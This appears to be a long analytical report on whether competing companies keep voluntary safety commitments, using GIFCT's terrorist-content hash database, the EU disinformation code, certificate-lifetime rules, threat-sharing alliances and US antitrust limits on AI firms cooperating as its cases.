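GIFCT began in 2017 as a joint project without its own staff. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. That September, at an event led by New Zealand's prime minister and France's president, the founders announced that GIFCT would become an independent non-profit, according to GIFCT's *About* page. The leaders' involvement suggests the companies were responding to governments as well as to the attack.

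GIFCT's main service is a database of hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a string of characters that software calculates from an image, video or document. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) explains how members use it:

1. A member finds a terrorist video on its platform and calculates the hash.
2. If the video fits GIFCT's shared definitions, the member adds the hash to the database. It shares neither the video nor any information about the user, and nobody can rebuild the video from the hash.
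3. When someone uploads a video to another member's platform, that platform calculates its hash and looks for a match.
4. If there is a match, the second platform reviews the video and decides what to do under its own rules.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six per item. Users often crop or re-edit a video before posting it again, and an altered copy can have a different hash. Nearly 120,000 hashes carry the label for a single killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022.

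GIFCT also issues an alert when an attack is likely to produce material online. Since September 2025, it has used three types of alert. A "perpetrator content incident" covers attacks filmed by the attacker or an accomplice. It allows members to share hashes of the footage and requires a formal decision by GIFCT's operating board, which consists of member companies. A "digital footprint incident" covers attackers who had a significant online presence but produced no such footage. An "incident advisory" covers events that are still unclear.

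GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) describes how the procedure worked after an attack in Kuching, Malaysia. GIFCT raised an alarm at 8:46 a.m. US Eastern time on 21 October and told its members, its advisory committee and the Malaysian government. It ended the alarm 31 hours later, partly based on members' reports of how often people were still trying to upload new versions. By then, members had added about 826 distinct items to the database.

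The full list in GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* gives these totals:

| Year | Alarms | Alarms that opened hash sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 28 | 10 |

Part of the recent increase comes from the new system, which covers a wider range of events. This explains the right-hand column less convincingly, because the older system also had alarms for filmed attacks. Either more attackers filmed their attacks or the board became more willing to act. Whatever the cause, GIFCT was much busier in 2026 than when X was a member.

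### What a member has to do

GIFCT has six membership conditions. A company must publicly prohibit terrorist activity on its service, let users report content and appeal decisions, regularly publish figures on what it removes, commit to respecting human rights, support civil-society groups that oppose extremism, and show a desire to explore new technical tools. It can meet the last condition by expressing interest in the hash database.

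These conditions change what some companies do. GIFCT says that during 2025, six platforms working with its advisers made a public commitment to human rights, and three published their first report on content removals. But the conditions concern policies and procedures, much as the chemical industry's codes did. They don't require a company to remove a given share of terrorist videos, or any particular video that matches a hash.

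A member can therefore stay and do very little. GIFCT listed 23 of its 39 members as using the database or connecting to it at the end of 2025. (It counts Facebook, Instagram and their owner Meta as three.) None of the seven platforms that joined in 2025 was on the list, although the list may be incomplete and connecting a new member takes time. The published figures cover the whole database, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular member added ten hashes in a year or 100,000.

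Even the totals are hard to interpret. GIFCT's reports for 2024 and 2025 both list 408,000 distinct items, although members added about 123,500 hashes during 2025. Most of the new hashes may have been for altered copies of known material, or members may have removed about as many items as they added. Members can comment on one another's hashes to help correct mistakes, but only about 2 per cent of hashes had comments.

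King and Lenox would expect free riding here, because outsiders can't see which members do the work. But competition would add little to the temptation. Few advertisers want to appear beside a video of a murder, so a platform doesn't usually lose business by taking one down. GIFCT asks far less of its members than the drone council does with its sixty-day test.

### How X stopped paying and then left

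Funding caused GIFCT more trouble than content rules did. WIRED reported in a 2024 investigation that GIFCT had a budget of roughly $4 million, most of it from three companies. X had suspended its payments, but the board chose not to expel it.

GIFCT's accounts show why one company could stop paying. Contributions from ordinary members were voluntary, although from the end of 2021 GIFCT suggested amounts based on members' revenue, with a leadership level above $750,000. Members gave $3,207,500 in 2024, GIFCT (2025) reported. If Meta, Microsoft and YouTube each gave at the leadership level, they supplied at least 70 per cent of that sum. This resembles what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small, except that X, a founder of GIFCT, was not small.

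X didn't withdraw from the work altogether. GIFCT lists it among the participants in its 2024 working groups, which reviewed the database and the alarm system and wrote guidance for gaming companies. X also had a seat on the board for part of this period. Some GIFCT members believed that this undermined the group's credibility, according to a Sunday Times report that Khaleej Times carried. They were concerned about material that Hamas was posting on X.

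In the summer of 2024 the board rewrote GIFCT's rules. Under the earlier rules, described in an older version of GIFCT's *About* page, the board included the founders, at least one other rotating member and new companies that met its leadership criteria. The chair of the independent advisory committee also took part, without a vote. By the time GIFCT published its report for 2024, the board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, and X was no longer on it.

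GIFCT then made membership dues compulsory in 2025. X left that year "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", in GIFCT's words. In the announcement, GIFCT thanked X for its contributions and did not mention dues or Hamas.

The board dealt with a non-paying member without using its heaviest penalty. X could remain a member without paying until dues became compulsory, when it had to pay, leave or openly break a rule. The timing suggests that the new rule hastened X's departure, but X may have had other reasons for leaving that year.

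GIFCT's finances improved in 2025. Contributions, including some from outside the membership, rose by 17 per cent to $3,760,921, while spending fell slightly to $3,239,223. This turned a shortfall of about $98,000 in 2024 into a surplus of about $522,000. The accounts don't separate the new dues from other income.

### How TikTok got in

TikTok, by contrast, wanted to join GIFCT but could not. Tech Against Terrorism, a separate organisation that advises platforms, had coached TikTok through its mentorship programme and accepted it as a member in September 2022 (Southey, 2022, *Announcing Tech Against Terrorism's Newest Member*). But a vote on admitting TikTok to GIFCT failed, according to WIRED.

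TikTok's competitors had a say in that decision. YouTube and Meta's Instagram offer short videos to much the same audience, and membership would have given TikTok a credential to show governments. Keeping TikTok out would have been a way to use a safety body for commercial advantage. However, many US politicians already distrusted TikTok because of its Chinese ownership, and a company could have worried about sharing sensitive information with it for the same reason.

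TikTok took part in GIFCT's working groups in 2024 and became a full member in 2025. It was still competing with YouTube and Instagram, so rivalry alone can't explain why GIFCT had kept it out. GIFCT had meanwhile changed its rules and taken over coaching applicants. At the end of 2025, TikTok was not on the list of platforms using or joining the hash database. If it had not connected by then, GIFCT had gained a large member whose videos were not yet being checked against the database.

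### GIFCT after X

GIFCT's membership has continued to grow, from 33 at the end of 2024 to 39 a year later and 44 in November 2026, according to GIFCT (2026). Its membership page now lists Bluesky, a direct rival of X. The AI company Anthropic joined in 2025.

Members can also elect up to two companies to the board each year, and they chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. When GIFCT (2025) announced the election result, it noted that an assessment of its effect on human rights had recommended opening the board beyond the four founders. The remaining founders still hold three of the five seats, and GIFCT's *Governance* page lists Meta as chair.

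Outside oversight is changing too. GIFCT has had an advisory committee made up mostly of civil-society experts, alongside governments, the European Union and a UN body. In October 2026 GIFCT and its board announced that they were changing how they work with such outsiders, and in November they announced a new Independent Advisory Council, according to GIFCT's *News* page. It is too early to say whether the council will have more influence than the committee, but neither kind of body can make a member remove anything.

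### Competition, cost cutting or a new owner?

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. He then dismissed much of its content moderation team, allowed banned extremists back and let anyone pay for a verification mark, according to a Sunday Times report retold in New India Abroad's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*. This history makes several of the causes introduced at the start of this report plausible at the same time.

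| What happened | What it most suggests | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| X stopped paying while Meta, Microsoft and YouTube carried on | Cost cutting or the new owner | The other three were also richer |
| X cut its moderation staff and restored banned accounts | The new owner, with cost cutting | Looser rules might also attract users from rivals |
| X left in the year dues became compulsory | Cost cutting | X gave a different reason |
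| A vote to admit TikTok failed | Competition | Distrust of its Chinese owner would have the same effect |
| TikTok and Bluesky later joined | Competition did not stop rivals from cooperating | Membership requires little |

X did have less money to spend. Fortune (2024) reported that X said in a lawsuit that year that its advertising revenue had plummeted after members of GARM, an advertisers' alliance that closed soon after the suit, stopped buying ads. But the contribution GIFCT suggested was small for a company of X's size, and cost cutting doesn't explain why X let banned extremists return. The new owner's priorities explain both decisions.

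Competition is a poor explanation for X's departure. X was the only one of the four founders to leave, and the only one with a new owner. YouTube and Meta stayed, although they faced TikTok, the rival that worried the industry most. If they had been losing many users because of terrorist content rules, they should have been tempted to leave too.

The failed vote is the best evidence of competition at GIFCT, but in that case rivals may have prevented a company from making a safety commitment rather than pushed it to give one up.

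### The case for shared tools

Defenders of GIFCT can accept most of this and still argue that it is worth having. Terrorist footage moves between platforms, so each company benefits when another finds it first. After a gunman murdered ten people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch stopped the livestream within two minutes, but copies spread on other platforms. In *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, Kramer (2022) argued from this case that platforms have a responsibility to work together as well as police themselves.

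Hash sharing also needs very little trust. Once a company's moderators have found and judged a video, sharing its hash takes almost no extra work and reveals no customer data or product plans. A company that receives the hash doesn't have to agree with the first company's politics, or even with its decision, because it checks the match and decides for itself. Members can therefore keep exchanging hashes during a dispute over, for example, a board seat.

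The service is also cheap. GIFCT spent $215,588 on the database and incident alarms in 2025, about 7 per cent of its total spending, though each company also pays its own engineers and moderators. Small platforms probably gain the most, because a company with three moderators could not find hundreds of thousands of terrorist images and videos by itself.

Members say they value sharing signals. Jud Hoffman, Discord's head of trust and safety, told GIFCT that it helps members collectively disrupt extremists faster. Members have also asked to share information that can't be shared as hashes, such as web addresses, and GIFCT has drafted a confidentiality agreement for this purpose. These requests are better evidence that members value sharing than praise in an annual report, because sharing more would create extra work for the companies that asked.

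In the same report, Jonathan Russell, who chairs the advisory committee, observes that extremists are using a wider range of platforms, including some with weak safety teams, and that commitment to cooperation has declined. Russell concludes that narrowing GIFCT's work when people need it most would abdicate responsibility.

This defence is persuasive about the database. It would be stronger if GIFCT reported how many uploads its members had stopped because of a shared hash, rather than how many hashes they had added. A platform that leaves can no longer check uploads against the database, because GIFCT gives access only to members that have signed its information-sharing agreement. That access was a selective incentive to stay, but X left anyway and lost a useful service, and people who want to find an attack video may look for it there.

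The features that protect GIFCT from bad politics also limit it as a precedent. Hash sharing works because it requires little of companies, benefits them directly, and leaves each of them the final decision. A consortium that asks its members to delay a product can't rely on any of these features.

### The EU's disinformation code

The disinformation code is more demanding. Platforms, advertising companies and others agreed on the first version in 2018, encouraged by the European Commission, the EU's executive. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. These include labelling political advertisements, giving researchers access to data, cooperating with fact-checkers and stopping people from earning advertising money from disinformation.

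Signatories do not have to accept every commitment in the code. Each chooses those it considers relevant to its services and then reports on them. A company can therefore reduce its obligations without leaving the code or asking anyone to amend it.

Twitter signed the 2022 version before Musk bought the company. In February 2023 the Commission criticised Twitter's first report under the code for containing too little information, and in May Twitter withdrew. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that Twitter's legal obligations remained.

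Breton was referring to the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Its main duties for those platforms took effect in late August 2023, three months after Twitter left. A company that breaches the law can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The coming law didn't keep Twitter in the voluntary code, and may even have made the code look less useful, since the company would have to answer to the regulator either way.

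The other large platforms stayed, but several cut their commitments as the Commission prepared to connect the code to the law. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, and that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the code gained its new legal status, Axios reported. Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, found that the largest platforms and search engines signed up to nearly a third fewer commitments in early 2025 than in 2022.

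The Commission approved the code in February 2025 as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, and the change took effect on 1 July. Signing remains voluntary, but the Commission can now use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a large platform is reducing the risks of disinformation. Independent auditors must check each year whether large platforms have kept the commitments they signed.

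That arrangement gives a company reasons both to stay and to promise less. Suppose a regulator tells the drone makers that it will treat membership of their council as a sign of good faith, but will also audit every promise they have made. A maker that has made ten promises and is sure of keeping six would do well to stay and withdraw the other four before the audit.

Legal exposure therefore explains the timing of the cuts better than competition does, because the law changed suddenly in the winter of 2024–25 and the companies' competitive positions didn't. US politics, which also changed suddenly that winter, is another possible cause. Meta announced in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of censorship in Europe. Competition may also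 have had some influence, since a platform that labels many posts as false could lose users to one that labels few. Meta replaced American fact-checkers with user-written notes, a system it took from X.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all remained signatories when the code became part of the legal system, which is consistent with the legal tie having kept them in. But they had also stayed before the tie, so the record doesn't show that any of them would otherwise have left. It is clearer that the prospect of audits made some of them willing to sign up to less.

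X remained subject to the Digital Services Act after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the act for misleading verification marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The code also covers advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, so the Commission could still penalize some of the same conduct after X withdrew its promises. The act doesn't generally require platforms to employ fact-checkers, so a company that drops that promise may face no penalty.

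### Leaving, doing less and changing the rules

The two bodies can be compared by what companies did when a commitment became costly or unwelcome.

| | Left | Stayed and did less | Had the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | X, in 2025 | X, when it suspended its payments | No sign of looser rules; the board made dues compulsory |
| EU code | Twitter, in May 2023 | Google and other large platforms, which dropped commitments by early 2025 | No need, because each signatory chose its own commitments |

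In both cases, Twitter did less before it left. It paid nothing to GIFCT for a time before its membership ended, and it gave the Commission a thin report before it abandoned the code. Membership lists would have shown no change until it resigned. Falling contributions and poor reports give earlier warning if the consortium publishes them for each company. The EU code required individual reports, so the Commission could criticise Twitter publicly within months. GIFCT's annual accounts and hash totals would not have identified Twitter as the member that had stopped paying.

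Both bodies also made it harder for companies to do less. GIFCT required every member to pay dues, and it lost one founder but continued to grow. The EU added outside audits to the commitments in its code, but the large platforms dropped many of those commitments beforehand. The results differed partly because GIFCT members couldn't choose a lower obligation once dues were compulsory, while signatories of the EU code could stay and drop the commitments they liked least.

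## Whether competitors can enforce safety rules on one another

X could stop paying GIFCT without losing any users. A company that issues web certificates has more to lose by ignoring its consortium, because browser makers are also members and can make their browsers reject its certificates.

A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website rather than an impostor's copy. The process has four steps:

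1. The bank applies to a certificate authority, an organisation that issues certificates, and proves that it controls its web address.
2. The authority issues a digitally signed file that contains the address, an encryption key and an expiry date.
3. When a customer visits the site, the browser checks the expiry date and whether the signature comes from an authority that the browser trusts.
4. If either check fails, the browser shows a warning that fills the page.

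Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, each keep a list of the certificate authorities they trust. An authority on those lists can issue a certificate for almost any website, so a careless one can endanger visitors to sites that have never used it.

Certificate authorities and browser makers vote separately in the CA/Browser Forum. To pass, a ballot needs the support of at least two-thirds of the voting authorities and more than half of the voting browser makers. The authorities can therefore block a rule that every browser maker wants, as they did in 2019.

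### How long a certificate may last

The Forum has argued for years about the maximum lifetime of a certificate. If a company sells its web address, it may still hold a working certificate and could use it to impersonate the new owner. Authorities can cancel a certificate early, but browsers often don't learn of the cancellation in time. In 2019 an authority could rely on 825-day-old proof that a company controlled a web address and then issue a certificate for another 825 days, so outdated information could remain in use for about four and a half years.

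Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce this risk, but websites must then replace their certificates more often. An authority that shortened lifetimes on its own could lose customers to rivals that still sold long-lived certificates. A rule for all authorities would have removed that danger, but most authorities twice voted against one.

| Ballot | Proposed maximum lifetime | Authorities' votes | Result |
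|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | About one year, down from about three | 1 for, 24 against | Failed |
| September 2019 | 398 days, down from 825 | 11 for, 20 against, 2 abstained | Failed, but Apple imposed the limit in 2020 |
| April 2025 | 47 days by 2029, down from 398 | 25 for, none against, 5 abstained | Passed |

Let's Encrypt was the only certificate authority to support shorter certificate lifetimes in 2017 (Helme, *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes*). Google proposed the next attempt to shorten them, and all seven browser makers that voted supported it (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). Entrust, one of the authorities that voted no, called the security problems hypothetical and cited polls of website owners by three Forum members (Bailey, *Ballot SC22*, 2019). Of the DigiCert customers who replied, 81 per cent opposed the change and 70 per cent used no automation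 to replace certificates.

At a Forum meeting in February 2020, Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject certificates issued from 1 September if they lasted more than 398 days. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting any authority that issued such certificates. Coclin (2020), writing for DigiCert in *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*, pointed out that Apple had acted unilaterally after the Forum voted the idea down.

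The authorities had won the vote, but it protected them for only a year because Apple didn't need anyone else's agreement. Any two-year certificates that an authority kept selling would have failed on Apple's devices, and few websites would have accepted showing a warning to every visitor with an iPhone.

In 2025 Apple proposed a much larger cut to certificate lifetimes, with support from Google, Mozilla and Sectigo, a certificate authority. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces the maximum lifetime in stages between March 2026 and March 2029. Since March 2026, SSL.com, another authority, has issued certificates that last 198 days. Its updated page, *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*, gives the next limits as 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Authorities will also have to confirm control of a web address every 10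 days to keep issuing certificates for it. A certificate could then remain valid for at most 57 days after the authority last confirmed control.

Six certificate authorities that opposed the 2019 ballot, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy, voted for the far stricter one in 2025. Three others that had opposed the 2019 ballot, including Entrust, abstained in 2025.

Apple's action in 2020 had shown that voting no might achieve nothing, which probably explains part of the change. But by then short certificate lifetimes were also less of a threat to the certificate authorities' sales. DigiCert was selling plans of up to six years, with software that replaces the certificates automatically, and SSL.com assured its customers that yearly billing would stay the same. Short lifetimes may now help the authorities sell automation.

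TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, agreed that shorter certificate lifetimes reduce risk but thought the final step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. In a statement that Helme reproduces in *Shorter Certificates Are Coming*, TWCA worried that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption.

### How Symantec and Entrust lost browsers' trust

Browser makers can also remove an authority from their lists. In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to suspicious certificates from Symantec, which owned several of the best-known certificate brands. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about those organisations' security weaknesses. Google had already dealt with a separate incident at Symantec in 2015,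 and said it no longer had confidence in the company's systems because of the pattern.

Google withdrew Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates in stages so that websites had time to replace them. Chrome began rejecting the oldest certificates in April 2018 and nearly all the rest that October. Symantec could have rebuilt its systems and applied to return, but it instead sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

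On 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from 12 November but continue to accept existing ones until they expired. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024), published a few hours before the announcement, traced Entrust's troubles with Mozilla and other browser makers back to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) replied for Entrust that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision.

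Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025 but remained a member of the Forum, and it cast one of the five abstentions that April. It still had a vote even though it could no longer sell a working product under its own name, because Chrome had stopped accepting its new certificates five months earlier.

### Why certificate rules became stricter

Certificate rules have held, which fits the view that consortia fail without penalties. Browser enforcement also removed the competitive reason to break them. When browsers reject certificates that are valid for too long, a certificate authority can't win customers by selling them.

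The rules are also easy to enforce. Every certificate contains an expiry date, so a browser can apply the limit automatically. More complicated failures take longer to judge, but certificate authorities have to publish reports on them, and anyone can read Entrust's record. Membership of the Forum therefore provides little of the cover for poor performance that King and Lenox described in the chemical industry.

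The browser makers also pay little for the rules they impose. Apple didn't lose certificate sales when it shortened lifetimes, whereas a drone maker that proposes a sixty-day test has to delay its own products. The browser makers are mostly the authorities' gatekeepers rather than their competitors. (Google is an exception, because it also runs a certificate authority, and so has some power over its own rivals.)

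The drone council would have similar power if a few online shops sold nearly every drone and each refused to stock models that hadn't passed the sixty-day test. The fifth maker could still launch after twenty days, but it would have almost nowhere to sell. If the shops didn't care about testing, the drone makers would again have to enforce the rule on one another.

Browser makers compete with one another, and if only one blocks a popular website, its users may switch to another browser. This gives browser makers a reason to move slowly and at about the same time. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* attributes Symantec's removal to a consensus across browsers. Apple's 2020 decision was less risky because certificate authorities could avoid any disruption by issuing certificates with shorter lifetimes.

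No regulator ordered these changes, which suggests that voluntary rules can hold without government backing, at least where a few members control access to customers.

### Security companies that share threat data

Cybersecurity companies have no such gatekeeper. Each learns about new attacks mainly from its own customers, so rivals could protect people better by pooling this information, but they also sell it.

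Suppose two security companies each discover 100 new malicious programs a day that the other has missed. If both share, each can block 200. If one takes the other's data and gives nothing back, it still blocks 200 while its rival blocks only 100, and it can advertise the difference. Each therefore does best by withholding its data, so both end up blocking 100.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models a related problem among companies that protect their own computers. In the model, sharing information lets a company reach the same level of security for less money, but it also tempts each company to free ride on what the others discover. Without some further incentive, companies will break an agreement to share.

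Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing information and investing in security reinforce each other. Sharing is also more valuable when customers regard companies' products as close substitutes, so strong competition can increase the benefit of cooperating. One reason is that sharing can soften price competition, which is good for the companies but is the kind of effect that worries antitrust officials.

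The two papers are consistent if sharing is more valuable in a competitive industry but each company still wants the others to do most of it. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which the security companies Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks started in 2014, tries to solve this problem by requiring every member to contribute. Its early rules set a minimum of 1,000 new malware samples a day per member. The alliance later replaced this count with a points system that also rewards members for explaining how an attack works.

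The alliance shares data only with members that contribute, so a company that holds back loses access to what the others find. If five companies each found 100 different malicious programs a day, a member that shared nothing would block only its own 100, while the other four would each block 400. The data are a selective incentive, a benefit the alliance can withdraw from members that don't contribute, so it doesn't need to fine anyone.

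GIFCT, by contrast, lets a member use its database without adding any hashes. A minimum contribution like the alliance's would exclude some of the small platforms that need the database most. The alliance can be stricter because all its members are security companies that already collect threat data.

A minimum still can't make members share their best information. A company could meet its quota with routine samples and keep an unusual discovery for its own customers. A points system reduces this problem if it values rare and detailed reports highly enough, but whoever sets the points must guess what is valuable before anyone has used it. The alliance also doesn't require its members to do anything that would lose them sales. It is therefore evidence that a rule can limit free riding on shared data, but it provides little evidence about whether competitors would keep a rule that delays their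 products.

### The emergency response to Conficker

Rivals sometimes cooperate without quotas or penalties when they face the same emergency, such as the Conficker computer worm. Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows and infected millions of machines. Every day, infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions, so the worm's makers could take control by registering just one of those addresses.

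Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated its lists of internet addresses, so defenders could register the addresses first. Microsoft, rival security companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed what became the Conficker Working Group. The worm's makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 internet domains, most belonging to individual countries. The group had no authority over the registries around the world, so it had to persuade them to block addresses.

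The group's own review, *Conficker Working Group: Lessons Learned* (2011), says the group's greatest success was stopping the worm's author from gaining control of the infected computers. Its greatest failure, according to the review, was that it couldn't clean those computers, and millions remained infected. Blocking addresses also couldn't stop every update, because the later version could pass updates directly from one infected machine to another.

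The review credited much of the success to trust among people who already knew one another and could act without waiting for formal approval. Working this way became harder as the group grew. Members disagreed about whom to admit, it was sometimes unclear who was in charge, and volunteers had to fit the work around their jobs. The review recommended more administrative support for a future group and criticised the US government for contributing little.

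We would expect some of this from Ostrom's work, because members knew one another, could see who was helping, and had a strong common interest in stopping the worm. They also gave up little business, since no security company could have sold customers a private solution that depended on registries in more than 100 domains. The group shows that competitors can organise quickly and without penalties, but it never had to hold its members to a costly promise over several years.

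### What US competition law forbids

Antitrust law may stop companies from jointly punishing a careless rival. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Because almost every contract restrains somebody, courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, such as a better product.

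In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics code that forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and design dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Congress had chosen competition, so the engineers could not justify restricting it by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

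The ruling does not ban safety standards. If the drone council requires every model to pass a crash test, its members can still compete to pass it first and at the lowest cost, and customers get a better product. But if the members agree that nobody will launch before March, they keep even safe drones off the market. The council's sixty-day rule falls between the two, and its lawyers would want evidence that proper testing takes sixty days.

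Punishing a rival carries legal risks. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people connected with an established manufacturer used their positions in a standards body to obtain a letter suggesting that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the standards body liable. Three years later, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*, it ruled that a buying cooperative had not automatically broken the law by expelling a member. Courts are more suspicious if a group controls something that companies need to compete.

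The more a company needs consortium membership to stay in business, the more effective the threat of expulsion is, but the greater the legal risk of carrying it out.

The certificate system largely avoids this problem because each browser maker decides for itself which authorities to trust. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements, so it did not stop Apple from setting a 398-day limit on its own, though a separate section of the act limits what a monopolist may do alone. If the browser makers had agreed with one another to exclude Entrust, their decision would have been harder to defend in court.

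### How a lawsuit ended GARM

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. GARM wrote common definitions of harmful content so that advertisers could keep their ads away from it. Most of those following its standards bought advertising space from social media companies rather than running them, so GARM was not a typical safety consortium. But its legal history is relevant to any group of competitors that agrees on a standard and refuses to do business with companies that don't meet it.

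| Date | X's lawsuit | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | X sues the federation and several advertisers; GARM closes within days | |
| September 2025 | | Settles similar concerns about two advertising agencies, Omnicom and IPG, in a merger case |
| March 2026 | A federal judge dismisses the suit | |
| April 2026 | | Accuses three more agencies of collusion, and they settle |
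| July 2026 | X settles with the federation | |
| August 2026 | X asks an appeals court to revive its claims against ten advertisers | |
| Later in 2026 | | Settles with Havas, the last of the six largest agencies |

X accused the advertisers of organising an illegal boycott through GARM. The federation said the allegations misrepresented GARM's work and had drained its limited resources. The judge dismissed the case in March 2026, 19 months after GARM closed.

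Judge Jane Boyle ruled that X had failed to show the kind of harm antitrust law covers (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). Lower revenue was not enough (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026). X and the federation have since settled (Holt, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*, 2026), but the appeal against the advertisers was still pending in the autumn.

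The Justice Department supports X's appeal to revive its case against advertisers, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, cites the Professional Engineers case to argue that members of a trade association can directly harm a company by bargaining with it jointly. The advertisers reply that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Elon Musk bought it, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* asks for clearer reasoning about harm but takes no position on whether the alleged boycott damaged competition.

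The FTC alleged that WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which buy advertising for clients, had agreed with their rivals on a common "Brand Safety Floor" for websites instead of competing to offer advertisers the best protection. It said the agreement had also cut off money to websites with disfavoured political views. A district court approved orders that bar the three agencies from setting common brand-safety standards of this kind, and a later FTC case produced a similar order for Havas. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, Campaign Asia noted in *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*.

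Settlements don't establish that common safety standards are illegal, and the FTC's concern about political speech may not extend to crash tests or computer security. But a voluntary body can close long before a court decides whether it did anything wrong. Litigation explains GARM's end far better than competitive pressure does, because the advertisers had not abandoned its standards to win business from one another.

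### How far AI companies may cooperate

AI companies run the least legal risk when they share warnings, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. Congress exempted such exchanges in a 2015 law set to expire after ten years. Technical details of an attack reveal little about a company's prices or plans, but a warning that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability could reveal much more. Companies would need to leave product details and the launch date out of such warnings.

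Several members of Congress want to give AI companies more protection. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which covers sharing information about risks from frontier models. Google supports the bill and expects it to help companies work together on standards and benchmarks as well as threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year.

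A related amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would exempt a company only if it could prove that it had acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purposes. The amendment would not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The Senate bill puts the same burden of proof on companies and would let the Attorney General seek a court order to stop them, according to PolicyRisk's *S5105* (2026).

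AI companies could therefore share a warning about a reckless competitor, but the House text wouldn't protect them if they jointly refused to do business with it. An exemption that works as a defence in court also doesn't stop anyone from suing. It might help a wealthy AI company win, but a small standards body could run out of money before the case ended, as GARM said it was doing.

An agreement to slow down is much harder to defend. If several companies postpone their next models because they believe that racing is dangerous, their argument is close to the one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. A joint limit on how capable new models may be would raise the same problem. Companies would have a better case if they agreed on particular tests and each released its model as soon as it passed, because the agreement would then concern product quality.

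Competitors that agree to slow development together risk being sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, but a company's lawyers have to consider it before the company agrees to any joint delay.

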